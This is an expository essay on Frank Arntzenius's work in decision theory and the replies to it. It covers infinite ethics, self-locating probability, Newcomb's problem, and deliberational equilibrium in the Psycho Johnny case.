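Meacham thinks Arntzenius and his co-authors excuse their theory's counterintuitive results too easily. He attributes to them a "Binding Principle", which they confirmed to him in correspondence. It says that if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for people who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He objects that someone who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision. Knowing everything would help people too, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who don't know everything.

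The excuse would be good if no theory could do better, but Meacham constructs one that does. His "cohesive" decision theory recommends the acts that a person would have bound herself to at the start, given her initial credences and utilities. It permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces, even if she can't bind herself. One objection is that it also permits her to refuse a piece she would be better off taking. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory, on which a person maximises expected utility in each choice separately.

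Meacham is right that the Binding Principle isn't a sufficient defence by itself, but the point that no single piece harms Eve doesn't depend on it. The principle would also be awkward for Arntzenius, who, like his co-authors, accepts causal decision theory. Meacham shows that evidential decision theorists could use it to answer an argument Arntzenius made against them in 2008.

### How to do good in an infinite world

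Utilitarians believe that one should bring about as much total welfare as possible, which makes little sense if the total is infinite whatever one does. If infinitely many people each have welfare 1 and somebody gives one of them chocolate, the total is infinite before and after. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this a threat of paralysis and points out that, in an infinite world, this form of utilitarianism would make ending world hunger and causing a famine morally equivalent. An infinite population is not far-fetched. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, notes that many physical theories give a tiny chance that a sentient being will form in any reasonably large region in a given time. If time goes on for ever, infinitely many will almost certainly form.

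Vallentyne and Kagan (1997), in *Infinite value and finitely additive value theory*, had proposed a way to compare such worlds. Roughly, one adds up the welfare in a finite region of each world and lets the regions grow. A world is better if its total gets ahead and stays ahead. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, objects that this only ranks worlds and gives no numbers, so it helps little when someone is uncertain about the results of her acts. Suppose world 1 is better than world 2, which is better than world 3. Whether she should choose world 2 for certain or a coin toss between worlds 1 and 3 depends on how much better each world is than the next.

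Bostrom's proposal does supply numbers, using the hyperreals, a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes, in which adding 1 to an infinite total makes it larger. A hyperreal stands for an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, such as the running totals of welfare as one counts more and more people. Comparing two sequences requires an ultrafilter, a rule that decides which sets of positions count. If the running totals go 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the result is 1 if the odd positions count and 0 if the even ones do. Arntzenius objects that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary, and that in a case like this it would determine what one ought to do.

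His own proposal is to apply the method of growing regions to acts instead of worlds. Let $U_i(o)$ be the total utility in outcome $o$ within the region reached at stage $i$. The expected utility of act $a$ at that stage is

$$EU_i(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o) \times U_i(o),$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if one does $a$. Act $a$ is better than act $b$ if $EU_i(a)$ eventually exceeds $EU_i(b)$ by at least some fixed amount and continues to do so, for every acceptable way of growing the region.

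Meacham imagines an infinite number of babies who each have welfare 2. One can leave them alone or take a gamble that gives every baby 3 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. In a region with $n$ babies, the expected utility is $2n$ if one leaves them alone and $5n/3$ if one takes the gamble. The gap grows with $n$, so one should leave them alone. Most real choices are easier, because people usually expect their acts to make a difference only within some finite region, and everything beyond it cancels out.

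Arntzenius's verdict on an act that affects infinitely many people can depend on where they are. In another of Meacham's examples, babies lie in a line that is endless in both directions. One option gives welfare 9 to every baby to the right of a certain point and 0 to the rest, and the other gives 1 to every baby. As the region grows, the first option comes to give the greater total, so Arntzenius recommends it. But if the same babies were rearranged so that each one who would get 9 was followed by ten who would get 0, every eleven babies would have a total of 9 under the first option and 11 under the second. This would reverse the verdict without changing any baby's welfare, which is hard to accept if only welfare matters.

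Meacham's alternative adds up the differences for each person and rules out an act only if it comes out worse in every order of addition. His method permits both options here, even if one raises the 9 to a million. Arntzenius's proposal gives more guidance, but it has to treat location as morally relevant.

### Which observer am I?

Infinity raises a similar problem for evidence. If a theory implies that every possible observation happens somewhere, nothing that anyone sees is inconsistent with it. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that one's evidence includes facts about oneself. Suppose 21 friends book a whole hotel with 21 rooms. One of them has read how many of the rooms are red but can't remember whether it was 20 or only one, and she thinks the two equally likely. She then goes to a room at random and finds that it is red. She already knew that someone would have a red room, but learning that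 she has one should raise her credence that most rooms are red from 1/2 to 20/21.

They generalise this into a principle for worlds with finitely many observers. Given a hypothesis about the world, one's prior credence in having a certain feature should equal the expected share of all observers' time taken up by people with that feature. The principle counts against theories on which most observers are Boltzmann Brains, short-lived minds that form by chance in empty space, because hardly any of them would have the experience of drinking tea at a keyboard.

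The physicist Sean Carroll has objected that reasoning of this kind seems to rule out ten trillion intelligent lizards near the star Tau Ceti just because we aren't lizards. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that the lizards make almost no difference if there are far more observers elsewhere. If there are none elsewhere, they accept the result. They compare this to a theory on which most human-like creatures have a different kind of DNA from ours. Finding out what our DNA is like would clearly count against that theory, and they see no important difference between the two cases. Schwarz, in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, thinks there is one. We pick out Tau Ceti as a star that we see from a distance, so the hypothesis is that there are many lizards somewhere other than where we are, which doesn't make it especially likely that we would be lizards.

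If there are infinitely many observers, counting cannot determine what share of them make observations like ours, because infinitely many do and infinitely many do not. Cosmologists therefore choose a measure, a rule for assigning shares to infinite populations. Arntzenius and Dorr argue that their own framework makes sense of this practice.

Philosophers still dispute whether one should treat all observers alike. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality alone doesn't require this, using Bertrand's paradox, in which different ways of dividing the same possibilities equally lead to different probabilities. In the draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (2026), Dogramaci, Goldstein, Hawthorne and colleagues discuss the worry that anyone who treats all observers alike may have to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann Brain. A bias towards being an ordinary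 observer would avoid this conclusion, but they find that it leads to new puzzles about Belief Reflection.

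## What is his deliberational decision theory, and does it work?

Deliberational decision theory is Arntzenius's account of how to choose when deciding on an act is evidence that another act would be better. It says that a rational person should end deliberation with credences, including credences about which act she will perform, that further deliberation would not change. The theory has held up well as an account of what she should then believe, but it does not determine which act she should perform. Arntzenius proposed it to prevent regret, and it may not do that either.

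In *No regrets* (2008), Arntzenius adopts the guiding maxim that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions, which he takes from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". He argues that both evidential and causal decision theory violate it. He called the two theories "incoherent" in the paper's first preprint (2007), but softened this to "unsatisfactory" in the published version.

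### Newcomb's problem

He argues against evidential decision theory with a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Mary may take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes.

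Evidential decision theory values an act $a$ using the probabilities of its possible outcomes $O_j$ given the act:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(O_j \mid a) \times U(O_j).$$

If a dollar has utility 1, taking box A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so Mary should take only box A.

Causal decision theory starts from the causal situations $K$ that she might be in, which are the different ways the outcomes could depend on her acts, and averages over them:

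$$CU(a) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_j P(O_j \mid a \text{ and } K) \times U(O_j).$$

The two causal situations are that box A contains $10 and that it is empty. If Mary's credence that it contains $10 is $q$, taking only box A is worth $10q$ and taking both boxes is worth $10q + 1$, so she should take both whatever $q$ is.

To decide between the theories, Arntzenius uses Desire Reflection, the principle that an option's desirability now should equal the desirability one expects it to have later. He models it on Belief Reflection and sets aside the cases of infinity and self-location that cause trouble for both. He needs only a weak version, on which conditionalizing on new evidence should never by itself violate the principle. Suppose Mary has a friend with the same initial credences and utilities, who has since learned more than she has but may only advise her how to act. Surely she should take the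 advice, and her better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

Now suppose Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees inside the boxes before she is paid, when she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If box A is empty, taking both boxes is worth $1 and taking box A alone is worth $0. If box A contains $10, taking both is worth $11 and taking box A alone is worth $10. Either way, she will hope she typed "both", and she knows this before she types.

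If she starts out thinking that she is equally likely to take one box or two, her credence that box A contains $10 is 1/2. She therefore expects that after looking she will value box A alone at 5 on average, and both boxes at 6. Evidential decision theory values them at 9 and 2 beforehand, because the probability it uses for the $10 depends on the act she is considering. Causal decision theory uses 1/2 for both acts, so its values are 5 and 6 from the start. It satisfies the weak principle as long as each causal situation, together with an act, fixes the outcome or at least its chance.

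Violating the principle can be expensive. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a case where people can look before they choose, with $1,000,000 and $1,000 at stake. An evidential decision theorist knows that she would take both boxes after looking, which would be evidence against getting the million, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. But if the fee is small, she will still be richer on average than the causal decision theorists who look.

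### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential decision theorists often argue from average winnings, asking why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they are so smart. In Mary's game, people who take one box win $9 on average and people who take both win $2, and everyone can foresee this.

Arntzenius replies that a predictor can reward any behaviour, even foolish behaviour. Suppose people see inside the boxes before they choose, and the predictor puts $10 in box A only for those who would still leave behind the dollar in the other box. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both take the dollar, so they find box A empty. Only people Arntzenius calls insane get the $10. Not everyone agrees that they are insane. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a newer rival, functional decision theory, recommends taking one box even when the contents are visible.

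Arntzenius also describes a case in which causal decision theorists end up richer. Mary must bet on one of two baseball teams, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. The payoffs are in dollars:

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 | +0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 | −0.70 |

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If he says she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If he says she will lose, she loses $1 by betting on the Red Sox and $2 by betting on the Yankees. An evidential decision theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

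This only works if she takes "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win" as her causal situations. If she used "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet would be a dollar better in each, and she would lose money too. Arntzenius recommends choosing situations that the agent doesn't expect to be correlated with her acts. But in Newcomb's problem he uses the contents of box A as the situations, and these are correlated with Mary's choice, so he has to restrict the advice to normal cases.

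Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, make two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, and it draws on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. One might suspect incoherence because Mary has to trust the announcement whichever team she bets on, while also thinking that she is free to bet on either and that her bet has no influence on the game. If the Yankees are going to win and she has heard that she will win her bet, then betting on the Red Sox would make the announcement false.

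Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed later explained that the comparison should depend on what a person can foresee on her own evidence. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people who have heard that they will lose. Schwarz answers that grouping people by their evidence already assumes evidential decision theory. He would group them by the facts they can't influence, such as what is in the box, but he admits he can't justify this without assuming causal decision theory. If he is right, the baseball example doesn't refute evidential decision theory, and Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory.

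Wells also finds Arntzenius's argument unsound, but offers a better example. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. People can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A reliable predictor has forecast which they will do. He turned a light on if the box contains the cheque and he forecast "free", and off if it contains the bill and he forecast "pay". In the other two cases he tossed a coin to set the light. People may look at the light or pay $2,000 not to.

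If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, paying for the box would prove that it contains the cheque, so an evidential decision theorist values paying at $3,000 and not paying at about $2,667. If the light is off, not paying would prove that the box contains the bill, so she values paying at about −$3,667 and not paying at −$4,000. She would pay in either case and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both the same chance of the cheque, so the evidential decision theorist can't blame her losses on worse opportunities.

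### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius thinks that causal decision theory has a more serious problem, decision instability. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that would kill all psychopaths. Pushing it has utility 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pushing has utility 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. His credence that he will push is therefore 1/90.

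At first, pushing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so according to causal decision theory he should push. Once he is sure that he will, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and pushing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (The article gives −80 by mistake.) He now prefers not to push, so he regrets his decision before acting on it. But if he becomes sure that he won't push, he is also sure that he isn't a psychopath. Pushing is then worth 10, so he regrets that decision too.

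Surprisingly, Johnny satisfies Desire Reflection. Beforehand, he gives a probability of 1/90 to learning that he will push and 89/90 to learning that he won't, so the value he expects pushing to have later is

$$\frac{1}{90} \times (-89) + \frac{89}{90} \times 10 = 8.9,$$

exactly its value now. But Johnny isn't just waiting for news about himself, because his decision settles which news he gets. If he decides to push, he can be sure that it will be bad. Piaf's maxim therefore asks for more than Desire Reflection does, and the case against causal decision theory depends on the difference.

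An evidential decision theorist in Johnny's place values pushing at −89 from the start and decides against it. She has no reason to change her mind, provided that her credences given pushing stay well defined and fixed once she is sure that she won't push. Arntzenius's case against evidential decision theory therefore has to come from Newcomb's problem.

### Deliberating to a standstill

Arntzenius wants to keep causal decision theory but stop Johnny from jumping straight to certainty. Johnny should instead raise his credence in pushing a little, adjust his credence that he is a psychopath to match, work out the values again and continue. The idea comes from Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Arntzenius describes this part of his article as "little more than an exposition" of Skyrms's work. At various stages Johnny's figures would be:

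| Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Value of pushing | Credence in pushing should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/90 | 0.01 | 8.9 | Rise |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 | Rise |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 | Stay |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | −9.8 | Fall |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 | Fall |

He stops when pushing is worth as much as not pushing. If $p$ is his credence that he is a psychopath, pushing is worth $-100p + 10(1 - p) = 10 - 110p$. This equals 0, the value of not pushing, when $p$ is 1/11, and his credence in pushing is then 1/11 divided by 0.9, or 10/99. The article gives 9/110 for $p$ and 10/110 for his credence in pushing, but with those credences pushing would still be worth 1, so he would have a reason to continue.

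This resting point is a deliberational equilibrium. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one exists whenever there are finitely many possible acts and situations and small changes in credence lead only to small changes in the updated credences. With two acts, a graph of the updated credence in pushing against the old one shows why. Both credences run from 0 to 1, so the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it. If it has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where updating changes nothing. A predictor who paid out only to people with final credences strictly between 0 and 1 could violate the continuity condition. Arntzenius answers that the laws of our world are very plausibly continuous, which would make such a predictor physically impossible.

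The theorem doesn't show that anyone will reach equilibrium. A person who changes her credences in big steps may keep overshooting it. Arntzenius isn't worried about this, because he thinks an ideally rational person would be in equilibrium all along. For him, the step-by-step story is only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists.

If there are several equilibria, Arntzenius says that an agent should be in one with the highest utility. Suppose a perfect predictor has put $10 in box A if he foresaw that Mary would take it, or $5 in box B if he foresaw that she would take that one. Being sure of taking A is an equilibrium, and so is being sure of taking B, since in each case the other box is empty. Arntzenius's rule favours A. This is sensible, but it is an odd answer for a causal decision theorist to give, because being sure of taking A doesn't put any money there and is only better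 news about what the boxes contain.

The theory is also connected to Nash equilibria in games, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Skyrms showed that the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria if all players start with the same credences about what everyone will do, treat the players' acts as uncorrelated, and know one another's rules for updating. Arntzenius admits that these are strong assumptions. Without them, the players may settle on credences that are incompatible with one another.

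### What should Johnny do?

Johnny ends up with a credence of about 0.1 that he will push, but he still has to push or not push. Game theorists would call his final state a mixed decision and usually think of it as letting a chance device choose. Arntzenius objects that people rarely have such a device, and that having one would add infinitely many options to the problem. He tentatively takes a mixed decision to be just the credences a person has in their acts at the end of deliberation. He therefore evaluates those credences and not the acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least".

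Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, agrees about the credences but thinks that ordinary causal decision theory already requires them. A blackjack player should look at her face-down card before asking for another, because she loses nothing by looking. Johnny likewise loses nothing by taking the result of his first calculation into account. If the result is that he prefers pushing, that is evidence about what he will do, and so about whether he is a psychopath. He should keep taking such evidence into account until there is none left. At that point pushing and not pushing are equally good, and Joyce says that he may do either.

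Joyce sees no reason to avoid an act just because one will regret it. If an expert warns someone that she will regret eating a very hot pepper, she learns something about the pepper and should expect eating it to be worse than she had thought. Johnny learns nothing comparable from foreseeing his regret. At equilibrium he thinks there is a 1/11 chance that he is a psychopath, in which case he would be right to regret pushing, and a 10/11 chance that he isn't, in which case he would be right to regret not pushing. A mistaken push is ten times as bad for him as a missed chance, so the two possible regrets balance when weighted by their probabilities. Arntzenius can't easily reply that Johnny should avoid both acts, since Johnny has no third option.

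A harder objection for Arntzenius is that people can regret mixed decisions too. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, illustrates it with two animals from a shelter, Tom and Tim, who are brothers and so belong to the same species. They are equally likely to be cats or dogs. Someone agrees to bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Either bet on Tim would be fair by itself, but this arrangement always picks the losing one. Johnny's mixed decision has a similar defect, because he is much more likely to push if he is a psychopath. With his equilibrium credences, the chance that he is a psychopath who pushes is 1/11, and the chance that he pushes safely is only 1/99. The mixed decision is therefore worth

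$$\frac{1}{11} \times (-100) + \frac{1}{99} \times 10 \approx -9,$$

while pushing for certain and not pushing for certain are both worth 0. As soon as he has made the mixed decision, he will wish that he had chosen one of the others. Plommer proves that the same is true of every mixed decision in cases like this, where the evidence depends on what the person actually does. If it depends only on the probabilities she chooses, as with a predictor who can't foresee how a coin will land, a mixed decision can be free of regret.

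Plommer accepts Arntzenius's final credences. If decision theory is only about credences, the theory survives, but it no longer satisfies Piaf's maxim. Neither Arntzenius nor Joyce resolves a further, practical difficulty. When Johnny sees his hand moving towards the button, his credence in pushing should rise above 10/99, which gives him a reason to stop. To push at all, he must either keep his credences fixed until it is too late to stop or go through with an act that now looks like a mistake.

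Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, would drop the requirement to reach equilibrium. He holds that causal decision theory gives the right advice at every moment for the credences a person has at that moment. Deliberation takes time and effort, and finding the exact equilibrium can be hard. Arntzenius's own figures contain a slip even for a problem with only two acts, which gives this point some support. Someone who sees that further thought would only end in a tie can "just pick". This is sensible advice for Johnny, but it leaves unexplained why one act would be better than the other. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, defends causal decision theory by arguing that Egan's objection fails if the options people choose between are intentions.

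Picking is less attractive when there is a safe alternative, an objection that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have raised against causal decision theory. Suppose a person can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes that contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever her credences, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. At equilibrium she is undecided between the boxes, but whichever she takes will probably be empty.

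Solomon (2025), in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, answers by appealing to risk aversion. On Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, people can rationally give extra weight to worse outcomes, so someone who thinks a box equally likely to contain $100 or nothing may prefer a guaranteed $40. This would make the envelope a rational choice for risk-averse people, but causal decision theorists who aren't risk-averse would still have to take a box.
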